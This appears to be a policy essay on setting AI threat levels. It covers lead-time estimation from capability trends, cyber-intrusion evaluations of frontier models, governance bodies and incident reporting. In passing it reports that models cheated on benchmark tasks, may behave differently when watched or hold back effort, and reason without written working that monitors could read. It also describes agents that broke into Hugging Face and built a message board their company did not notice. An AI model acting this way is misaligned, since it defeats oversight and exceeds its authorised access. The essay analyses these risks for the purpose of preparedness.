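To set a threat level that reflects imminence, analysts need to estimate lead time, the interval between a warning and the danger's arrival. The simplest way to estimate it for AI is to extend a trend. Analysts choose an indicator that grows steadily, decide what value would be dangerous, and work out how long the indicator will take to reach that value.

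### The simple estimate

If x is the indicator's value today, T is the dangerous value and D is the time the indicator takes to double, then:

lead time = D × log₂(T ÷ x)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the indicator's current value. Suppose the danger begins when models can finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person 64 hours, and today's best model can finish 8-hour ones. Task length must then double three times to reach the threshold. If it doubles every four months, the lead time is 12 months.

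Nobody knows the threshold precisely. If the danger begins at 16 hours, a quarter of the assumed 64, only one doubling is left and the lead time is 4 months. If it begins at 256 hours, four times the assumed figure, five doublings are left and the lead time is 20 months.

The doubling time is uncertain too. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With three doublings to go, that revision cuts the lead time from 24 months to 14, although only three months passed between the two estimates. If analysts allow for a fourfold error in the threshold and any doubling time between four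 and eight months, the lead time is anywhere from 4 to 40 months.

The formula also assumes a constant pace, which may be wrong if AI speeds up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this with a capability scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI surpasses human experts in every science. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. An analyst who projected the pace of the first half forward would expect the second half to take 15 months too, which is a year too long. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observation, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes some acceleration plausible.

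### Thresholds in words

The calculation needs a number for the threshold, and companies mostly define theirs in words. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it can use unknown flaws to break into well-defended systems remotely, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Testers have to decide how well defended a system must be and how much help is meaningful. Two careful teams could easily choose different tests, with models passing one a year before the other.

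A test may only loosely resemble the harm it is meant to represent. For example, in AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

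This test is in some ways weaker evidence than a real attack would be. Nobody was defending the network, and an intruder who fails seven times in ten gives real defenders several chances to notice. But the test also required more of the model than a criminal would, because it had to do everything alone. Criminals could take over whenever it got stuck. The model completed 22 steps on average, so a skilled partner would have had about ten left to do. Criminals can also look for a company with worse defences than the simulated one.

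An official could therefore read the April result as proof that the danger had arrived or as a sign that it was still some way off. Touzet and colleagues say that one of the field's main research needs is a validated way to translate laboratory results into estimates of real-world risk. Without one, a fourfold uncertainty about the threshold is reasonable.

### Sudden jumps

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results.

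| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One cyber test went from too hard to too easy within one generation of models. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Every model AISI tested had a success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so nobody could have used the results to predict how the next model would do.

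*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the credentials of the research division's administrator. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks.

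None of that explains why Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. Part of the reason may be that a long attack fails if any one step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack in only 3 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 72 percent. A modest improvement in skill can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The same applies to real attacks, so the harm could also arrive suddenly, even if skill grows smoothly.

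Tests with several grades of difficulty show a less abrupt change between the same two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges. The improvement is still large, but the test can measure further progress. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the grades are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

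In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Some of the difference may reflect specialisation rather than general progress, because the second model was built for coding. Even so, if an institution reviewed its threat level every six months, the entire rise could have happened between two reviews.

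Such jumps are hard to predict from developers' plans, because a company can make a model much better at hacking while trying to build a better office assistant. AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### Abilities that tests miss

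Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give in a test. Testers choose the model's instructions, tools, time limit and scaffolding (the software that manages its work). METR first tries different scaffolding on a set of practice tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. If testers skip that work, they may report that a model can't do something when it only lacked a suitable tool.

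A limit on running time can by itself determine a test's result. AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months comes from tests that allowed each model 2.5 million tokens of text. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the smaller limit, AISI might have recorded that the model couldn't break into the network.

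Users can keep finding better tools for a model after its release. AISI's 2025 report on AI trends considered scaffolding a key factor in progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company can also keep training a model after its first test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step hacking test, in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the version AISI had tested in April. The later version also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. The difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, but the industrial control result is harder to dismiss. A threat level updated only when a model with a new name came out would not have reflected that result.

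### Tests that are too easy

To measure a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails. METR bases its task-length estimates on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to Understanding AI, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, METR could no longer put a useful upper limit on its ability. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if the doubling time is four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

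Harder tests don't stay useful for long. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set by a third and increased the number of tasks that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The next month, it reported that models had nearly exhausted the new set too (*February 2026 progress report*).

Cheating makes high scores even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Sol's task length was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, far beyond what the test can measure, according to eWEEK (2026). The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or 18 months at the same pace. The lower figure may be too low, since Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, while the higher one credits it with work it didn't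 do.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Published test results lag behind AI development. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published its findings on 1 December, after OpenAI had released the model. METR needs at least one or two weeks for each measurement and skips some important models. Its public list for spring 2026 had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

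Companies also use new models internally before they release them. OpenAI announced 27 days before the public could use Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. If the best published score is four months old and the indicator doubles every four months, the most capable model may already score twice as high. A publisher without access to the companies' own results should subtract that delay from its lead time.

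### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary use will seem safer than it is, and one that holds back effort will seem less capable. In December 2026 AISI reported that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

Testers have partly relied on reading what models write while they work, where a model might write that it was in a test or that it would give a deliberately weak answer. That evidence is becoming less complete because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best of the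 earlier models that AISI tested could only solve 6-minute problems this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Testers now have fewer ways to find out why a model failed, so a failure is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago. These findings don't prove that any model is hiding a dangerous ability. Solving a problem without writing out the reasoning isn't deception, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

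### Why a failed test seldom rules an ability out

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, at least under the test conditions and provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answer. But a model that fails might still be able to do the task on another attempt or with different tools.

A dangerous capability can be missed when testers make only a few attempts. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, ten tests will all fail about 35 percent of the time. A criminal who makes 20 attempts with the same model has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 95 percent confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 straight failures. At the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $130,000, which a government could afford for its most important tests.

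Running a test more times won't help if the setup is wrong. A model that lacks a necessary tool will fail every time, whether it is run ten times or 300. Failure is better evidence that a model lacks a capability if experts have spent weeks trying to get it to succeed, and if it also fails at easier versions of the task. Where the model fails also matters. A model that gets stuck at step 2 of a 32-step attack is probably further from being dangerous than one that gets stuck at step 31, although both score zero on a test that counts only complete attacks.

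### Safety margins

Engineers in older industries leave a margin between what they expect and what they design for. Analysts can do the same by acting well before an AI indicator reaches the estimated threshold. The margin should depend on how long preparations take.

Suppose electricity companies need eight months to strengthen their networks, and the indicator doubles every four months. They have to begin two doublings ahead, when the indicator is at a quarter of the threshold. If the real threshold might be four times lower than the estimate, they have to begin at one sixteenth of the estimate. But if the threshold turns out to be four times higher than the estimate, they will have started two years before the danger, 16 months earlier than they needed to.

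In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold in cybersecurity. This gives it a safety margin without having to measure how close a model is to the threshold. The approach works well for precautions that a company can afford to apply to every model, but less well for expensive ones such as halting a training run.

A safety margin also requires a test that measures partial progress toward the threshold. If the only possible results on Zero Energy were "solved" and "not solved", nobody could have acted when a model was a quarter of the way to solving it. Testers could instead record how many steps a model completes, as AISI did with The Last Ones, and set the warning at a certain number of steps.

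### More tests and human trials

Frequent tests shorten the time in which an ability can go unnoticed. An indicator that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual tests, but only by about 19 percent between monthly ones. Testers could run a short set of tasks often, and the full set only when the results change or a model gets major new tools.

Researchers may eventually be able to detect an ability while a model is still learning it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes experiments with small models in which a known internal structure formed before the ability that depended on it. The ability took about 1.19 times as much training to appear as the structure did, so if the structure formed on day 50, the ability would appear around day 60. In 39 of 40 cases, the ability appeared within the predicted interval. But the paper doesn't claim that this works for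 the largest models, and for most dangerous abilities nobody knows which structure to look for.

Trials with human volunteers can measure how much a model helps a person, which automated tests don't. AISI did not measure this for Zero Energy, and acknowledged that a human guiding the model could improve its results. A trial needs many volunteers because people vary so much. When METR timed skilled professionals on its tasks, it estimated that 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. If 2 of 20 volunteers succeed without AI and 6 of 20 succeed with it, the difference could still be due to chance.

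Such trials take so long that a better model may appear before they end, so they are probably most useful for calibrating automated tests. If a trial shows that people begin to benefit substantially once a model scores 60 percent on an automated test, testers can use that score as a threshold for later models, though they should recheck it when people learn to use the models in new ways.

### Forecasts and error ranges

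A forecast is more useful with a range, because people can prepare for the early end, but the range can still be too narrow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of METR's measure for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 60 percent chance of falling between about 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours that February. At one doubling every four months, the best model would reach about 68 hours by December, well above the range. However, nobody can properly score the forecast, because METR's test is unreliable above 16 hours and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wider than the forecast's range.

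Another forecast failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models would be able to do 7-minute tasks without written reasoning by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests, according to the original post.

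*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the public evidence that such forecasts rely on. Of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR task length. METR was also the source of 73 percent of the quantitative results in the sample, so an error in its methods would affect most of them. Costa concludes that a forecast should specify which version of which test it refers to and how results from old and new versions compare, not that forecasting is impossible.

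METR is unusually open about its errors. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explained that a statistical mistake had inflated some recent estimates by making the fitted curves too shallow, and that correcting it lowered them by up to 20 percent. Excluding public tasks would cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Most other reasonable choices gave estimates inside the published interval, which was very wide. A threat-level publisher could similarly print a range for the lead time beside the level, with the assumption that affects it most. For example, "four to 20 months, mainly because we don't know how much skill an attack needs" would be much more informative to electricity companies than "about a year".

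### The case for planning by trends

Despite these problems, AI progress has followed some trends fairly closely for years. METR found that steady doubling fitted its results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It sees no sign of a slowdown, and it found similar growth in other fields, although models handle much longer tasks in some fields than in others.

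Input errors also have a limited effect on trend forecasts. If METR overestimates the length of every task by a factor of two, the doubling time doesn't change, and the date at which models reach a given length moves by only one doubling time. A planner who used the old seven-month doubling time for a year in which the true figure was four months would have ended up about five months behind, which is a serious error but smaller than the uncertainty about where the threshold is.

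*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises governments to treat the recent shift towards earlier forecast dates as a real signal, because several independent methods show it and the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. It also advises that security measures respond to demonstrations of capability. Zero Energy shows the risk of this approach, because GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months when AISI published its demonstration, and defenders who waited for it would have started late.

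Trends are less reliable over a few months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. Measurements this imprecise can't show whether progress sped up last quarter. They also track general ability, and a particular attack may become possible much earlier or later than the average suggests.

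A rough estimate is still good enough for some decisions. If the lead time is somewhere between 4 and 40 months, electricity companies that need three years to replace old control equipment have to start immediately, because a six-month delay would make them late even if the lead time is 40 months. Measures that take a week, such as restricting remote access to the network, can wait for the next test result.

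## Who should declare the level, and what should follow?

It is hard to decide who should set a public threat level because most of the people who know AI models best work for the companies that sell them. There are four main candidates.

| Body | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The best, but only for its own models | Weak, because it profits from what it rates | Hours or days | Damaged by the incidents of 2026 |
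| National safety or security institute | Good if a law or agreement provides it; may include secret intelligence | Depends on its distance from ministers | Days or weeks | Depends on trust in the government |
| Independent scientific panel | Only what others hand over | Strong if members declare their interests | Usually months | Probably the highest |
| International body | Poor without a treaty | Strong towards companies, weaker towards governments | Usually months | Varies by country |

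### A test of self-rating

Companies can act fastest. OpenAI published its August 2026 warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. An outside body would first have had to obtain the test results.

Later that month, it became unclear who at OpenAI was doing the rating. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company as saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led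 the team.

Both accounts agree that senior staff now handle separate subjects, but they differ mainly on whether those staff still form a team. The rating process evidently kept working, since OpenAI issued its warning about Astra about a week after the reported change and settled the rating a few weeks later. But outsiders could not check who had assessed the model or whether anyone was still responsible for all the subjects together. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, recalls that in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI, promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, and disbanded it within a year.

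Even an intact team would not have had the final say. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders were also preparing to take the company public, which gave them a financial reason to prefer a lower rating. A law could at least require companies to name the person responsible for ratings and to notify a regulator when that changes.

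Outside auditors could help. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset that company. The auditors would be more credible if a public body picked them and received their findings directly.

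### Dividing the work

An international body would be more independent of the companies, but it could easily end up relying on news reports. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its AI risk oversight team. The OECD says such entries do not represent its official views.

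International organisations are better placed to agree on definitions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes in *AI risk thresholds* that countries set common thresholds and national regulators apply them. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines what national nuclear regulators should do, and each country decides how to do it. CFG wanted countries to commit to creating AI regulators by the end of 2025. A year after that date, the US Congress was still considering bills to create one.

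A national institute is probably the best body to set the level, because it can test models and receive secret intelligence. A scientific panel could then review its work and publish any disagreement. The institute should not also decide how the government responds. Britain keeps its terrorism analysts separate from ministers in this way. Similarly, in American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules.

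### How evidence would reach the institute

A 2024 proposal for "coordinated disclosure" of dangerous capabilities adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability, whether a company, an outside tester or a whistleblower, would tell a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies and companies that can defend against the danger, ideally before criminals hear of it. The most serious cases, such as those that could kill hundreds of people, would go to the president and the National Security Council.

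The proposal recommends sorting reports the way American cybersecurity officials sort software flaws. "Track" means officials keep watching, "attend" means senior staff should deal with the problem sooner than usual, and "act" means leaders should respond as soon as possible. These categories describe how urgently to respond, so an ability that poses a moderate threat might need urgent action because a fix is available today.

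The proposal estimates that a coordinating office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Persuading companies to report would be harder than funding the office. They worry about leaks, and about prosecution if a test shows that a model can work out classified nuclear information, so the proposal includes legal protection for those who report. It also built on a 2023 presidential order that required companies to share some test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

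Written reports will miss things that employees suspect but haven't measured. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that officials regularly interview staff at AI companies, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. In one of its scenarios, a model already speeds up a company's AI research two- or threefold, and its successor speeds it up tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to contact. An official who interviewed them every month might hear about the acceleration long before any published test showed it. Wasil and colleagues also want the most sensitive developers to have resident inspectors, who work inside the company and don't depend on an employee speaking up.

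Some governments already require incident reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several sets of rules. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes a further proposal.

| Rules | Status | What companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
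| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with EU law | Serious incidents | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious security breaches |
| Ortega's incident regime | Proposal | Anything that weakens the company's case that a model is safe for national security | 24 hours |

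A short reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Bilge writes that the agents had also built a message board inside OpenAI that the company didn't notice for months. Reporting laws therefore also need to require companies to monitor for incidents.

An incident rule can also fail to cover a dangerous ability that hasn't caused an incident yet. Ortega's definition is designed to avoid this. Before releasing a model, a company would have to explain why it doesn't threaten national security, for example by arguing that it can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. If a later test showed that it could, the company would have to report the result even if nobody had been harmed. But the proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not have covered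 the August finding about Astra. The EU code is more forward-looking because it calls for companies to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have defined.

### What could follow from a higher level

| Measure | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | The evidence is incomplete | Tests can themselves cause incidents |
| Restricted release | A model is dangerous in the wrong hands | Too late once anyone can download the model |
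| A halt to training | The danger could arise inside the company, or from the next model | Expensive, and competitors may continue |
| Emergency powers | Serious harm is imminent or under way | Leaders may misuse them or act too late |

Testers have to run a model to test it, so more testing carries risk even when it seems the safest response. Bilge points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing or training at the time. A level that calls for more tests should therefore require testers to isolate the model from the internet.

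Emergency powers are of little use without a plan. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, found no clear thresholds for when loss of control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough to contain the system, particularly if it has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. The report recommends that companies agree in advance how to escalate a warning and rehearse doing so. Wasil and colleagues also want government drills, with the plans revised after each one.

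China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidance for AI services defines four levels of incident severity. Zhang and colleagues argue that China still lacks a good way to prevent such emergencies, and that it should require companies to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The leading American companies have thresholds, but there is no national emergency plan to connect them to.

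### Who would have the power to act

Three bills in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but their powers differ:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
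- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is the best match for a threat level because it covers training as well as release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. An indicator that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time.

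Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge could review a temporary order after it took effect instead of before. "Imminent" is also a high bar for AI because the lead time is so uncertain.

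The government could start assessing the danger without a new law. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed a council of company scientists and intelligence and security officials that would meet weekly. The council would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models, and then write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against each. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president.

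Making one official accountable is a good idea, because nobody could later claim the warning had gone to somebody else. But the council would be a poor choice for setting a public level, because company scientists would be judging their own employers' products. The council would also ask for the "most dangerous plausible story" behind the evidence, which is sensible for emergency planning but would push a threat level too high. It could instead pass its evidence to a separate group of analysts who set the level.

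### Raising a level

Suppose a national institute rates the danger that criminals using AI will cause a regional blackout. The current level is 2, and level 3 means such a blackout is likely within twelve months. The institute requires two independent kinds of evidence.

On a Monday, an AI company finds that an unreleased model can take over a copy of a control system that many electricity networks use. The company tells the government coordinator within 24 hours. The coordinator marks the report "act" and sends it to the institute, the energy department and the manufacturer of the control system. On Thursday, an electricity company reports that intruders used an older AI model to attack the same equipment. Government testers then take another week to reproduce the AI company's result on an isolated network.

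The institute's analysts now have a capability test and a real incident, so they raise the level to 3. They inform the energy minister, who decides on the government's response but can't change the level. Not everyone sees the same evidence:

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Government testers and the manufacturer | The full attack and the flaw behind it |
| Electricity companies | Which equipment is at risk and how to protect it for now |
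| The minister | The assessment, its uncertainties and the possible responses |
| The public | The new level and its definition, the two kinds of evidence, any dissent among the analysts, what electricity companies must do, and the date of the next review |

Electricity companies hear first so that they can restrict remote access before criminals learn there is a flaw to look for. But officials could use that reason to delay bad news indefinitely, so the rules could require the institute to publish the level within, say, 14 days of the decision, even if some repairs are unfinished. The institute would withhold the flaw, the name of the equipment and the details of the attack. A few security-cleared members of the scientific panel could examine the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports the level.

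### Lowering it again

On the day it raises the level, the institute publishes its conditions for returning to level 2. Before it does so, companies that supply at least 95 percent of homes must have repaired the control system, and outside testers using the best available models must have failed to break in.

Three months later, companies that supply 97 percent of homes have made the repair. The testers fail 300 times in a row, which makes a success rate above 1 percent unlikely. Then another company announces a more capable model. The analysts keep the level at 3 while the testers try that model, and lower the level two weeks later, after the testers fail with the new model too.

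The institute publishes the test results and the share of homes still at risk, but not the names of the companies that haven't made the repair, since that would give criminals a list of targets. The level falls because the networks are harder to attack, even though the AI model is as capable as before. It could rise again if someone finds a new flaw.

The government should lift the precautions gradually. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its paused research tasks one by one, restarting some under new controls and keeping others paused until further changes were made. Electricity companies could likewise restore remote access at a few sites first and watch for intruders.

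### Should the responses be automatic?

If a higher level automatically triggers expensive measures, the people who set it may hesitate to raise it. The World Health Organization, for example, faced pressure to delay phase 6 in 2009. An AI institute whose decision would halt a company's training run could face even more pressure, including from that company, which also supplies the institute's evidence.

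Tying cheap and expensive responses to the same level can delay the cheap ones. Suppose a response costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. The response is worth its cost when the probability of the danger is above C ÷ L. If a blackout would cost $2 billion, spending $20 million on extra control-room staff to prevent it is worthwhile above 1 percent. A halt to training that costs $500 million to prevent the same blackout is worthwhile only above 25 percent. If level 3 triggers both, analysts who worry about the cost may wait until they are 25 percent sure, long after the extra staff became worth paying for.

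If no response were automatic, officials would have to argue about each step during the emergency, when they have the least time, and could easily do nothing. The former cybersecurity chief argues that institutions repeatedly discount warnings because acting before the danger is certain seems costly or alarmist.

Automating only measures that are cheap and easy to reverse would answer the objection better. At level 3, extra staffing, isolated testing and faster incident reports could start immediately. A halt to training would need a separate decision by a minister or regulator, who would have to make it within a few days of the level rising and publish their reasons. Analysts could then raise the level without shutting anything down themselves.

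OpenAI already uses an automatic rule on a small scale. If its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is reasonable when a pause affects one research task. The same rule would be much harder to justify for a national halt to AI training, because even a week may not be enough to settle what the evidence shows and a mistake would be very expensive.

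## When does raising the alarm do more good than harm?

Weather forecasters have long dealt with this question. They can rarely be certain that roads will freeze, and a council that waits for certainty will salt them too late. A simple formula gives how likely ice must be for salting to be worthwhile, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

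Under the cost-loss rule from the previous section, protection is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above C ÷ L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If protection costs $1 billion and prevents a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 1 percent. At a 3 percent probability, the expected loss is $3 billion and protection is worth buying, but at 0.5 percent the expected loss is only $500 million and protection costs more than it saves. If the protection has only a one-in-five chance of working, it prevents $20 billion of the loss on average, and the threshold rises to 5 percent.

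Anyone who follows this rule will give many false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to help for an hour lose about $60 of work, and a wolf would kill about $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, and up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false even if he makes no mistakes.

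### A loss with almost no limit

When the possible loss is human extinction, the rule would require a permanent alarm. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A $1 trillion precaution that prevented extinction would then be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 80,000. Counting future generations would bring that threshold close to zero. Nobody can show that the danger from AI is that small, and people would soon ignore an alarm that never stopped, as Americans did with a terrorism threat level that never fell below yellow.

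Officials can avoid a permanent alarm by comparing how much each extra measure reduces the risk with how much it costs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion cyberattack. Isolating test systems costs $200 million and halves the chance to 1 percent, which saves $1 billion on average. Restricting access to the most capable models halves the chance again, but it costs another $1.5 billion and saves only $500 million. If the initial chance rises to 8 percent, the restrictions reduce it from 4 to 2 percent and save $2 billion, so they become worthwhile. A higher threat level could mark that point. Test systems would stay isolated whether or not officials raised the level.

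Extinction would be so great a loss that almost any measure that helped prevent it would be worth the drawbacks. But if careful developers stopped work and careless ones took the lead, the risk could go up, and a halt would be a bad idea even if it had no other drawbacks. Supporters of a measure with serious drawbacks therefore need evidence that it works, and can't rely on the size of the loss alone.

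### Do people stop listening?

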